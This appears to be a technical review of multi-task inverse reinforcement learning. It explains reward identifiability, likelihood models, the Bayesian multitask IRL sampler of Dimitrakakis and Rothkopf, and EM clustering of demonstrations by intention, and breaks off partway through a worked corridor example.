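# Multi-task and one-shot inverse reinforcement learning: how earlier methods transfer knowledge between tasks, and what they assume the tasks share

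## Learning a reward from demonstrations, for one task and for many

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades following distance against speed, lane preference and several other things. Abbeel and Ng can drive and could easily demonstrate this trade-off, but they admit they could not confidently specify it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already characterised all the reward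 functions for which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

Most IRL work infers one reward for one task, so a robot that must learn thirty tasks needs thirty separate sets of demonstrations. Multi-task IRL is meant to reduce that number by reusing knowledge from tasks already learned. Which knowledge can be reused depends on how one describes a task.

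### The parts of a task

All the definitions use a small example from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011). An expert walks across a 5 × 5 grid from a start cell to a goal cell, where the walk ends. Some cells are puddles and the rest are plain ground.

The cells are the *states*. The *actions* are the moves north, south, east and west. The *dynamics* are the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; in the simplest version, every move succeeds. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward t steps away weight γᵗ. These four parts make up the *environment*. An environment plus a reward function is a *Markov decision process*, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. In IRL, a *task* is an environment with an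 unknown reward function, which the learner must infer from demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and, usually, actions.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* in a state is the total discounted reward that an agent following it collects on average from that state onwards. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

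Few IRL methods infer a separate reward for every cell. They use a *feature map* φ, which describes each state by a short vector of numbers, and assume that the reward is linear in it: R(s) = w · φ(s). In the grid φ has three entries, which mark whether the cell is ground, puddle or goal, and the *reward weights* w say how good or bad each of them is. Abbeel and Ng define the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted features that it collects on average:

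μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The value of a policy from the start state is then w · μ(π). Suppose the start and the goal lie in opposite corners, γ is 0.9, and the weights are −1 for ground, −5 for puddle and 20 for the goal. A dry route of eight moves has feature expectations of about (5.70, 0, 0.43) and a value of about 2.9. A route of the same length that crosses puddles at its third and fourth moves has feature expectations of about (4.31, 1.39, 0.43) and a value of about −2.6.

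Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible w. Abbeel and Ng built their guarantee on this. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the learner's value is at most ε below the expert's, whatever the expert's true weights are (provided their absolute values sum to no more than 1). They state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward, but copying an expert in one fixed environment does not require recovering it.

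### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

If every reward weight is zero, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore fits any demonstration in any environment, and IRL needs a further principle to rule it out.

Other useless rewards also fit the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for all others. If the positive amount is the same in every state, the expert earns the maximum reward at each step and is therefore optimal. Such a reward only restates the policy, so if the puddles move, it still rewards the walker for following the old route.

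A less obvious family comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the states, with Φ = 0 where the walk ends, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at each step cancels the −Φ(s′) added at the next, because the next step is discounted by one more factor of γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state. In the grid, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the goal. With γ = 0.9, the first step towards the goal, from eight moves away to seven, adds 1.7 to the reward, and a step straight back subtracts 0.2. The reward looks quite different, but the value of every policy from the start rises by exactly 8, so their ranking is unchanged.

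Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of hand-designed bonus rewards to bonuses that lack this form. For example, a bonus for each step towards the goal, with no matching penalty for steps away, can reward an agent for walking back and forth forever. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that lacks this form, except positive rescaling, may alter the optimal policy.

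How much freedom does this leave? Cao and colleagues count it for an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and who therefore takes every action with some probability. In the grid, a reward for each pair of cell and move consists of 25 × 4 = 100 numbers. The expert's policy, known perfectly, supplies 25 × 3 = 75, since the four probabilities in a cell must sum to 1. That leaves 25 free numbers, one per cell (counting the goal as an ordinary cell). Their theorem says exactly what they are. For any function v of the states, the reward

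f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π the optimal policy and v its value, where λ is the size of the randomness bonus. The terms in v are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. That average uses the dynamics, so two rewards that are interchangeable in one environment need not be interchangeable in another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that ambiguity of this kind persists with unlimited data, and argue that it does harm only where the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in use. Carrying a reward to a new environment is such a use. (Demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can, as Cao and colleagues prove, fix it up to a constant.)

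A short feature vector rules out many possible rewards. The distance-based shaping above is not a weighted sum of ground, puddle and goal, so a learner restricted to those three features cannot learn it. Different rewards can still produce the same behavior, though, as when puddle weights of −5 and −50 lead to the same dry route.

### Two ways to score a reward against a demonstration

Many IRL methods choose between candidate rewards by likelihood, the probability that an expert with that reward would have produced the recorded behaviour. Computing this probability requires a model of how a good but imperfect expert acts, and the multi-task literature mostly uses two such models.

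One model applies to single actions. A *Boltzmann policy* picks each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

where the sum runs over all actions b and the scale β sets how closely the expert keeps to the best action. Take two moves with Q-values of 10 and 8 and the β of 0.5 that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use. The scaled difference is 1, so the better move has probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the other about 0.27. At β = 0 both have probability one half, and at β = 5 the worse move almost never occurs. Doubling all rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so the size of the inferred rewards means little until someone fixes β. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

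Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted the three weights of the puddle grid to one demonstration in this way, using gradient ascent. The goal received the highest weight, and puddles received a lower weight than ground. Under the fitted reward, the recorded path had a probability of 0.1662. The path was one of many shortest routes, so it could have avoided the puddles by chance, but its likelihood is higher if the demonstrator avoided them on purpose.

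The other model applies to whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the distribution over paths that matches the expert's feature counts and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which is to say that it has maximum entropy. When moves always succeed, the answer is

P(ζ|w) = exp(w · f_ζ) / Z(w)

where f_ζ is the sum of the features along path ζ and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability grows exponentially with the reward. For random dynamics Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation which assumes that the randomness has little effect on what the expert does.

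The gradient of the log-likelihood is simple. The logarithm of P is w · f_ζ − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average feature count under the model, so

gradient = (expert's feature counts) − (learner's expected feature counts)

If the expert enters no puddles and the current weights imply 1.2 puddle entries per walk, the puddle component of the gradient is −1.2 and the puddle weight falls. The two counts would agree at the maximum, but with one dry demonstration they never do, because the model always gives puddles some probability. The component stays negative, and the likelihood alone would push the puddle weight down without limit. A reasonable limit has to come from outside the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that tends to keep weights small. Other tasks are another possible source.

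The two likelihoods can give the same path different probabilities under the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The trajectory model gives each path a third. The action model splits the probability evenly between the two first steps, then splits one half again, so the paths get 50%, 25% and 25%, and these figures change on the return trip. On their data, some 13,000 trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers before filtering, the trajectory model did slightly better. Its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.79% of the distance, against 77.30% for the action model. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found the reverse on a 16 × 16 grid with short demonstrations, where their action-level method beat six others, including maximum entropy, once it had 30 or more trajectories. Neither model seems to be better in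 general, and comparing multi-task methods partly means comparing the likelihood models they use.

### The inner loop

Both likelihoods take a lot of computation. Q-values and expected feature counts depend on the reward and the environment, so the learner must recompute them each time it changes the weights. This repeated solving of the environment is the *inner loop* of IRL.

In the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, each gradient step includes 100 rounds of value iteration, a procedure that updates every Q-value from the values of the states one move ahead. Even on the 5 × 5 grid, which has 100 pairs of cell and move, changing three weights once takes 10,000 updates. Ziebart and colleagues compute action probabilities by sweeping backwards from the possible end states, then count visits by sweeping forwards from the start. Their road network had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions,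 so they reduced the computation by considering only a limited class of reasonably good paths. Abbeel and Ng run a full reinforcement learning solver once per iteration, and used 30 iterations for each driving style. All these methods need the dynamics or a simulator.

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018) report timings in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that show how much this step dominates. Their multi-task method starts each new task with an ordinary single-task run of maximum entropy IRL, then adds its own computations. On a 32 × 32 grid, the single-task learner took 16.6 seconds per task and the whole method took 17.1. On a highway simulation, the times were 18.3 and 21.4 seconds. Sharing knowledge took much less time than repeatedly solving the environment. They conclude that a learner would soon become unusable if it had to repeat the inner loop for all its earlier tasks whenever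 a new one arrived.

### What "many tasks" can mean

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues consider one person with several goals, such as a driver who drives carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next. If each recording is labeled with its goal, the problem splits into separate IRL problems. Without labels, the learner also has to work out which of several hidden reward functions, called *intentions*, explains each recording.

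Several experts may also do the same job in different ways. Mendez and colleagues simulated 100 drivers, each with a preferred lane and speed. Abbeel and Ng had earlier recorded five driving styles, for two minutes each, and learned each one separately. They fitted a collision weight of −0.08 for the "nice" style and +0.23 for the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. These two styles share the same features but have collision weights of opposite sign, so a single reward fitted to both would not describe either one accurately.

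The tasks may also be different altogether. Mendez and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table. The rewards differ, but both tasks involve handling crockery, and breaking a wine glass is bad in both.

At the opposite extreme, Ziebart and colleagues treated each taxi destination as a slightly different decision process and fitted a single weight vector to all trips by 25 drivers. This makes the strongest available assumption, that all tasks share the same reward weights, and leaves nothing to learn about the individual driver.

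Researchers accept such assumptions because demonstrations are hard to collect. Mendez and colleagues gave their learners 32 demonstrations per task in the grid world and 256 per task on the highway. A simulated expert can supply that many, but a householder would not. Abbeel and Ng prove that a number of demonstrations proportional to k log(2k/δ) is sufficient, where k is the number of features and δ the permitted chance of failure. If a learner knew from earlier tasks that only 6 of 64 features mattered, this number would fall by a factor of about 15 at δ = 0.05.

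They also tested this on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions, most of them without reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which regions had a non-zero reward, though not how large the rewards were. The experimenters provided this information, but experience with related tasks could also supply it. The factor of 15 is a ratio of worst-case guarantees, and Ziebart and colleagues report a much weaker, logarithmic dependence on the number of features for their method, so the actual saving varies with the method.

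### What tasks can have in common

Two tasks may share any combination of states, actions, dynamics and features. The grid shows what happens when one of these changes and the others change as little as possible.

| What changes | In the grid | What remains usable | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 8 × 8 cells in place of 5 × 5 | The three reward weights | The old policy and any cell-by-cell reward, which have no entries for the new cells |
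| Actions | Diagonal moves in place of compass moves | The weights, and any reward that depends only on the cell | The old policy, and any reward for particular moves |
| Dynamics | Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction | The weights; the old policy still runs | The old policy may no longer be optimal, and its feature expectations are out of date |
| Features | Distances to coloured objects in place of ground, puddle and goal | The old policy, and any cell-by-cell reward | The weights, which no longer refer to anything |

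New states or actions also require new transition probabilities, but the rule that a successful move shifts the walker by one cell stays the same. Similarly, moving a puddle changes the feature vectors of some cells, but the second entry still means "puddle", so the weights still apply. Mendez and colleagues rely on this when they scatter coloured objects differently for each task and describe every cell by its distance to the nearest object of each colour. When they also vary the number of colours, the vectors differ in length, so weights from one task do not fit a task with a different number of colours.

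A change in the dynamics is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the states, actions and reward stay the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this case, with two decision problems that have different transition probabilities and discount factors. In the grid, once moves can slip, a sensible expert keeps away from the edge of a puddle, so the demonstrations change although the reward has not. Puddle weights of −5 and −50, which led to the same route when moves could not slip, can now lead to different routes.

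The dynamics also determine whether tasks can share the inner loop. Mendez and colleagues write that the repeated policy learning in some earlier multi-task methods would become infeasible for many tasks if the tasks did not share a state and action space. A shared space is not enough to prevent this, because Q-values also depend on the transition probabilities. Two grids with identical cells and moves, one slippery and one not, need separate solutions for every candidate reward.

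## A joint prior on rewards and policies: Bayesian multitask IRL

Bayesian IRL uses a *prior* to keep the inferred reward within reasonable limits. The prior is a probability distribution over rewards that the researcher fixes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the result to give the *posterior*, the probability of each reward given the demonstration. A puddle weight of −5,000 may fit a single dry walk slightly better than −50, but if the prior gives such extreme weights a very low probability, they will still be improbable in the posterior.

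For a single task, the researcher has to choose the prior by judgement. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) did this for small test problems in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, and mentioned that they had begun to extend the approach to a population of agents. Their *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents the extension, in which the learner estimates the prior for each task from the other tasks.

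### Tasks as draws from a population

The model has a *hyperprior* η at the top, which is a distribution over possible populations. One draw from η fixes a population, made up of a distribution ψ over rewards and a distribution ξ over policies given a reward. Each task m then receives its own reward Rₘ and its own policy πₘ, and an expert who follows πₘ produces the task's only demonstration dₘ:

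(ψ, ξ) ~ η,  Rₘ ~ ψ,  πₘ ~ ξ(· | Rₘ),  dₘ ~ πₘ

The researcher chooses η and records the demonstrations, and the learner infers the rest. The tasks can be different jobs done by one person, or the same job done by people with different preferences.

If the learner already knew ψ and ξ, the posterior would split into one factor per task, and a demonstration of one task would carry no information about any other. All transfer between tasks therefore comes from learning about ψ and ξ.

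Pooling helps most when a demonstration is short or uninformative. Suppose the hyperprior allows two populations of walkers, equally likely at first. In one, 90% of walkers dislike puddles, and in the other 10% do. If two walkers clearly go out of their way to stay dry, the odds for the first population rise to 81 to 1. A third walker takes a path that never comes near a puddle. That demonstration alone leaves the probability that this walker dislikes puddles at 50%, but pooling it with the other two raises the probability to 89%. If the third walker had made ten detours around puddles, the other two would hardly change the estimate.

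With a wrong hyperprior, more tasks can make the learner more certain of something false, as the same example shows. Suppose about half of all walkers dislike puddles, which neither population allows. Among 100 walkers, 52 stay dry and 48 do not. Each dry walker multiplies the odds of the 90% population by 9 and each wet one divides them by 9, so the learner ends up favouring that population by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. With a hyperprior that gave some probability to every proportion, the learner would have settled near 52%.

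### The reward-policy prior

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe two versions of the model. In the one they call the multitask reward-policy prior, a reward is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each state, that add up to 1. The *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over such lists, has one parameter per state. Raising a state's parameter raises its expected share of the reward, and when all the parameters are large, the rewards of different tasks resemble each other. If most tasks in a population reward the same corner of a grid, the learner can represent this with a large parameter for that corner.

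Fixing the sum of the rewards keeps their size separate from the scale β of the Boltzmann policy. In their single-task paper, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had given each state-action pair an independent reward between 0 and 1, which did not separate the two.

The constraint also rules out penalties. This does no harm when the agent acts forever, because adding a constant to every reward then raises the value of all policies equally. It matters in the puddle grid, where the walk ends at the goal. Adding 5 to the earlier rewards of −1, −5 and 20 makes them 4, 0 and 25. The dry route to the goal is then worth about 33.5, but wandering on dry ground forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so a walker maximizing the shifted reward would avoid the goal.

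The model uses Boltzmann policies whose scale (c in the paper) follows a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers. The whole population shares this distribution's parameters, so the tasks also share information about how carefully the experts act.

The simplest way to compute the posterior is Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats these steps K times:

1. Draw a population from the hyperprior.
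2. Draw a reward and a value of c for each task from that population.
3. Solve the environment for the Q-values of each reward, form the Boltzmann policy, and compute pₘ, the probability that it gives to the actions in demonstration m.
4. Give the whole draw the weight p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M, where M is the number of tasks.

The learner divides the weights by their sum, then estimates the reward of task m as the weighted average of the K rewards drawn for it. Step 3 is the inner loop, so with 10,000 draws and 20 tasks, the learner solves the environment 200,000 times.

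### Why plain sampling fails with many tasks

The product in step 4 causes a worse problem than the number of solves. A draw gets a high weight only if it contains a good reward for every task. If it has good rewards for nineteen tasks and a very poor one for the twentieth, its weight is close to zero, so the nineteen good rewards contribute almost nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the factors pₘ are independent and log-normal, and that their logarithms have variance 1. These assumptions are for convenience and do not come from the paper. The effective share of the samples is the fraction that would give the same accuracy if all weights were equal. It is the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares, which here equals exp(−M). With one task, 37% of the samples are effective, and with five tasks, 0.67% are. With ten tasks, less than one sample in 10,000 is effective,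 so a single draw would usually dominate the average. Keeping 100 effective samples with 20 tasks would take about 49 billion draws.

A variance of 1 is probably too low for all but short demonstrations. If one candidate policy gives each of 50 observed actions a probability 10% lower than another does, their likelihoods differ by a factor of nearly 200.

The published algorithm creates this waste by multiplying the tasks' likelihoods before averaging, but the hierarchy also allows averaging first. Given a population, the tasks are independent, so the learner could draw many rewards from that population, average the likelihood for each task separately, and then multiply the averages. When all tasks have the same known dynamics, it could solve each reward once and score it against every demonstration.

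Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which keeps a current set of rewards, proposes a new set, and moves to it with a probability that depends on how much better it explains the data. They expect this sampler to be more efficient if one can find a good way to make proposals. Proposing fresh rewards for all tasks at once, for example, would rarely produce a set that the sampler accepts.

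### The policy-optimality prior

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann assumption awkward and hard to justify. Their alternative, the multitask policy-optimality prior, asks the researcher how far from optimal the expert is likely to be. The calculation begins with the policy and works back to the reward:

1. Combine the demonstration with a prior over policies, and sample K policies that could have produced it.
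2. Take a finite set of candidate rewards, sampling them from a prior if the full set is infinite.
3. For each policy i and reward j, compute the loss ℓᵢⱼ, the largest amount in any state by which policy i falls short of the best policy for reward j.
4. For each tolerance ε, divide the probability among the rewards under which the policy loses less than ε. Average the result over the prior on ε and over the sampled policies.

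In a simple example, a single sampled policy has losses of 0, 1 and 3 under three candidate rewards that are equally likely beforehand, and ε has an exponential prior with parameter 1. The probability that ε is below 1 is 0.632, and all of it goes to the reward with zero loss. The probability that ε is between 1 and 3 is 0.318, which is split equally between the rewards with losses 0 and 1. The remaining 0.050 is split equally among all three. The resulting probabilities of the rewards are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.02.

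However, every policy has zero loss under a reward that gives every state the same value, such as zero. This reward therefore belongs to the tolerated set for every ε and always gets at least as much support as any other reward with the same prior probability. Under the Boltzmann model, a constant reward makes the expert choose at random, so 50 consistent choices among four actions would be very unlikely and count as evidence against it. In the policy-optimality model, only the prior over rewards can make constant rewards less probable.

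The policies come directly from the demonstrations, so this sampler has no product of weights and avoids the collapse described above. But as printed, it also seems to lose the transfer between tasks. It draws populations from the hyperprior, samples policies for each task given that task's own demonstration, and computes the rewards from those policies. No step lets one task's demonstration change the probability of a population and thereby affect another task. In the reward-policy sampler, the product of weights provided this link between tasks.

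### A bound on the sampling error

For the policy-optimality prior, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error that comes from using K samples. Their Theorem 1 concerns rewards between 0 and 1. Let V be the value function of a reward and V̂ its estimate. Then the expected size of the largest error in any state satisfies

E ‖V − V̂‖∞ ≤ (2 + ½ √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) √K)

With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the right-hand side is 3.52/5, or about 0.70. An agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the bound is about 3.5% of the possible range. The bound would be 6.1 with 100 samples, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.08 with a million.

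The percentage error is larger when rewards must add up to 1. In a five-state environment, the average reward per state is then 0.2, and an agent that spends equal time in each state has a value of about 4, so an error of 0.70 is more than a sixth of a typical value.

The proof in the appendix appears to have a small gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expectation, to one state at a time, but then treats the result as valid for all states at once. The standard fix makes the bound also depend on the logarithm of the number of states. The theorem essentially still holds, since for γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000 the bound rises from 0.70 to about 0.75 with five states and 0.83 with a hundred.

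The theorem covers only finite sets of rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf leave infinite sets, such as all Dirichlet rewards, to future work. The theorem bounds the distance between the computed posterior and the exact one, but the exact posterior may be far from the expert's reward if the demonstration is uninformative or the hyperprior is wrong, however many samples the learner draws. The reward-policy sampler has no comparable finite-sample bound, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note that such a bound would need stronger assumptions because of the weights.

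### What the experiments compared

One set of experiments used the *chain* task with a discount factor of 0.95. In this task, an agent in a row of five states can collect a small reward at the start or go to the far end for a large one. In a comparison of sampling methods, averaged over 1,000 runs, a single Metropolis–Hastings chain did slightly better than plain Monte Carlo.

To measure the gain from pooling, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks, with rewards drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. They compared the reward-policy prior with an imitator, which copies the observed behaviour without inferring a reward. The prior's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks, but pooling may not be the cause. An imitator with one demonstration per task has much less to copy than one with ten, so the advantage of a single-task learner with a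 sensible prior might have grown in the same way.

They also varied the length of the demonstration on a single chain task. The policy-optimality sampler was consistently better than the imitator, while the reward-policy sampler converged slowly and became very inefficient with more data. The likelihood of a longer demonstration is a product of more probabilities, so fewer random draws fit it, and the weights can concentrate on a few draws even with one task.

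The stronger test used random environments in which each of four actions leads to a different quarter of the states, though the quarters may overlap. The researchers drew a set of Dirichlet parameters, then drew the rewards of 20 tasks from the resulting distribution. Each task came with one 50-step demonstration from a Boltzmann expert with c between 2 and 8. They measured how much total value each learner's policies lost compared with the best policies for the true rewards, averaged over 100 runs.

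The baselines were the demonstrator, Ng and Russell's linear programming method, the Bayesian sampler PolicyWalk (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the game-theoretic method MWAL, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's single-task sampler, which fitted one reward to all demonstrations. Even the single-task sampler produced better policies than the demonstrator. This is possible because a Boltzmann expert sometimes picks poor actions, while a learner that has inferred the reward can pick the best action every time. The multitask sampler clearly outperformed the single-task one, and its lead grew with the number of tasks.

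This comparison isolates the value of letting rewards differ, since the two samplers model the expert in much the same way. The single-reward learner slowly got worse as tasks were added, because each new demonstration came from a different reward, which it had to merge with the others. Its assumption that all tasks share one reward is the most extreme case of a wrong hyperprior.

The test tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy that the learner assumes. The results therefore show that the learner can estimate a population of that form, but not how well it performs when the population has another form, such as two sharply separated groups of experts. The usual Bayesian model for that case is a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows such groups and infers their number.

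### What the tasks must share

The tasks must share the same states and actions because each task draws its reward from ψ, which is a distribution over reward functions on one fixed set of states and actions. With the Dirichlet prior, each reward function divides one unit of reward among the cells of one grid. A ψ learned from 5 × 5 grids therefore does not fit an 8 × 8 grid, and the model has no way to match cells between the two. Because the model uses no feature map, it can learn only that walkers dislike particular cells, not that they dislike puddles in general.

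The assumption about dynamics is looser. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require the dynamics of all tasks to come from one distribution, which may or may not let them differ between tasks. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner keeps a probability distribution over them and averages the values over that distribution. This works less well than knowing each task's dynamics. If half the grids are slippery, for example, the averaged values will be wrong for both kinds of grid. But step 3 of the reward-policy sampler solves each task separately, so it could use different known transition probabilities for each task with almost no change. If the tasks had different states, the method would need a different prior.

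Two later summaries of the method need some correction. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) correctly describes a hyperprior over joint distributions of rewards and policies, but places the method among those that assume a known number of reward functions. In the original, each demonstration has its own reward, so there is no number of groups to specify. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) lists it among methods that require a finite state space, an inner loop and rewards that are linear in hand-made features. The first two requirements apply to the published algorithms. The third holds only trivially, because a reward with a separate value for each state is linear in state indicators, which don't need to be designed by hand.

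### Later Bayesian methods

Work since 2011 has largely removed the inner loop from Bayesian IRL. The main idea is to guess the Q-values and compute the reward from them, which takes one step:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′,b)]

On the 5 × 5 puddle grid, this takes 100 short calculations per candidate, compared with 10,000 for value iteration. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces a sampler based on this idea, ValueWalk, and times it against PolicyWalk. When the grid grew from 9 to 144 states, the time per effective sample rose from 0.86 to 246 seconds for PolicyWalk, but only from 0.20 to 0.77 seconds for ValueWalk. The two methods' posteriors matched on the small grid.

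Sampling is still slow on larger problems. On simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simpler distribution until the two are close. It trains one neural network for the reward and another for the Q-values together, using only recorded data. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses variational inference to fit a distribution over rewards.

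AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 random grids, where its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The paper introduces QVIRL, which models the uncertainty in the Q-values, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. It averaged 19.7 in Pong, close to the 20.0 of a strong method that does not estimate uncertainty.

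ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL avoid most of the computation that made the 2011 samplers impractical, but each infers one reward for one environment and transfers nothing between tasks. All three could take a hyperprior, since the prior on rewards is a separate term in each. QVIRL would be an interesting candidate because its reward is a function of features and actions. A population of such rewards could cover tasks with different states, provided the features kept their meaning and the actions stayed the same.

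Bayesian methods for learning several rewards have made less progress in scaling up. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) kept the inner loop but divided the sampling for a Dirichlet process mixture among eight processors, which made it 4.79 times faster on a 10 × 10 grid. However, the score for grouping the demonstrations fell from 0.80 to 0.14 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), because the processors' results no longer merged correctly.

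*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct way to reduce the computation that many tasks require, though its method is not Bayesian. It puts the experts' policies into a table with one row per task and one column per state-action pair. Each entry is the logarithm of the action's probability relative to that of a reference action. The method assumes that every row is a weighted combination of the same k basic rows. Once the policies are known, an almost linear calculation gives the rewards, so the learner does the slow part once for each basic row and combines the results. In the paper's experiments, the running time grew as the number of tasks to the power 0.21, so doubling the tasks added about 16%. With 128 tasks, the method was up to 13 times faster than solving each task separately.

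As in the hierarchical model, pooling means that an expert need not visit every state, as long as the experts who do visit a given state are varied enough to reveal how the basic rows behave there. Tran and colleagues can also predict behaviour under new transition probabilities.

The saving depends on a shared space even more than the 2011 model does. The table's columns are the state-action pairs of one environment, and calculating the rewards requires that environment's transition probabilities, so k solutions can serve all tasks only if all demonstrations come from the same dynamics. To pick one reward among the many that fit each policy, Tran and colleagues also assume that a known weighted average of the reward over the actions in each state is the same for all tasks. If rewards depend only on the state, as the Dirichlet rewards do, that average is the reward itself, so the assumption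 would give every task the same reward.

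## Grouping unlabelled demonstrations by hidden intention

The hierarchical model gives each demonstration its own reward and assumes that the rewards resemble each other. If the experts fall into a few distinct kinds, a learner can share data more directly by inferring which demonstrations share a reward and fitting one reward to each group. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed this in 2011 for settings where demonstrations are easy to record but hard to label. In a train station, for example, a camera records some people buying tickets and walking to their trains and others waiting in a visible spot to pick someone up, but the footage has no labels for their intentions.

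EM clustering assumes there are at most K intentions and more than K demonstrations, with at least one demonstration of each intention. It also assumes that each demonstration follows a single intention throughout. The researcher chooses K and supplies the environment and the feature map.

### Guessing labels and fitting rewards in turn

Suppose that intention j has reward weights wⱼ and accounts for a share ρⱼ of the demonstrations. The probability of demonstration dᵢ is then a mixture:

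P(dᵢ) = Σⱼ ρⱼ P(dᵢ|wⱼ)

If the demonstrations were labelled by intention, the learner could fit each wⱼ to its own demonstrations. Because they are not, the log-likelihood contains a sum over intentions, and the learner cannot fit one set of weights without the others. *Expectation–maximisation* (EM), a standard method for models with missing data, handles this by alternating between two steps.

The E step holds the weights and shares fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute zᵢⱼ, the probability that demonstration i belongs to intention j:

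zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ ∏ πⱼ(a|s) / Σₗ ρₗ ∏ πₗ(a|s)

The products run over the steps of demonstration i, and πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for wⱼ. The full probability of a demonstration also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every intention, so they cancel.

The M step holds these probabilities fixed and maximises the expected log-likelihood, which splits into two terms:

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ log ρⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ log P(dᵢ|wⱼ)

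Only the left-hand term contains the shares. They must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint gives the maximum at ρⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The right-hand term contains the weights and separates into one sum for each intention. Each sum is the usual IRL log-likelihood, except that demonstration i counts as a fraction zᵢⱼ of a demonstration. The learner can therefore use these fractions to run *maximum-likelihood IRL*, the single-task method that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used on the puddle grid, once per cluster.

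### One round with two goals

A walker stands in a long corridor with a café at the left end and a shop at the right end. A step to the right earns w and a step to the left earns nothing, so a positive w means the walker is heading for the shop and a negative w means it is heading for the café. Far from both ends, the walker's position doesn't affect later rewards, so the Q-values of the two moves differ by w. With β = 0.5, the walker steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w/2)).

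The learner has three demonstrations: right-right-right, left-left-left and right-right-left. It starts with two clusters of equal share and rough guesses of w = 0.81 (p = 0.6) for the shop cluster and w = −0.81 (p = 0.4) for the café cluster.

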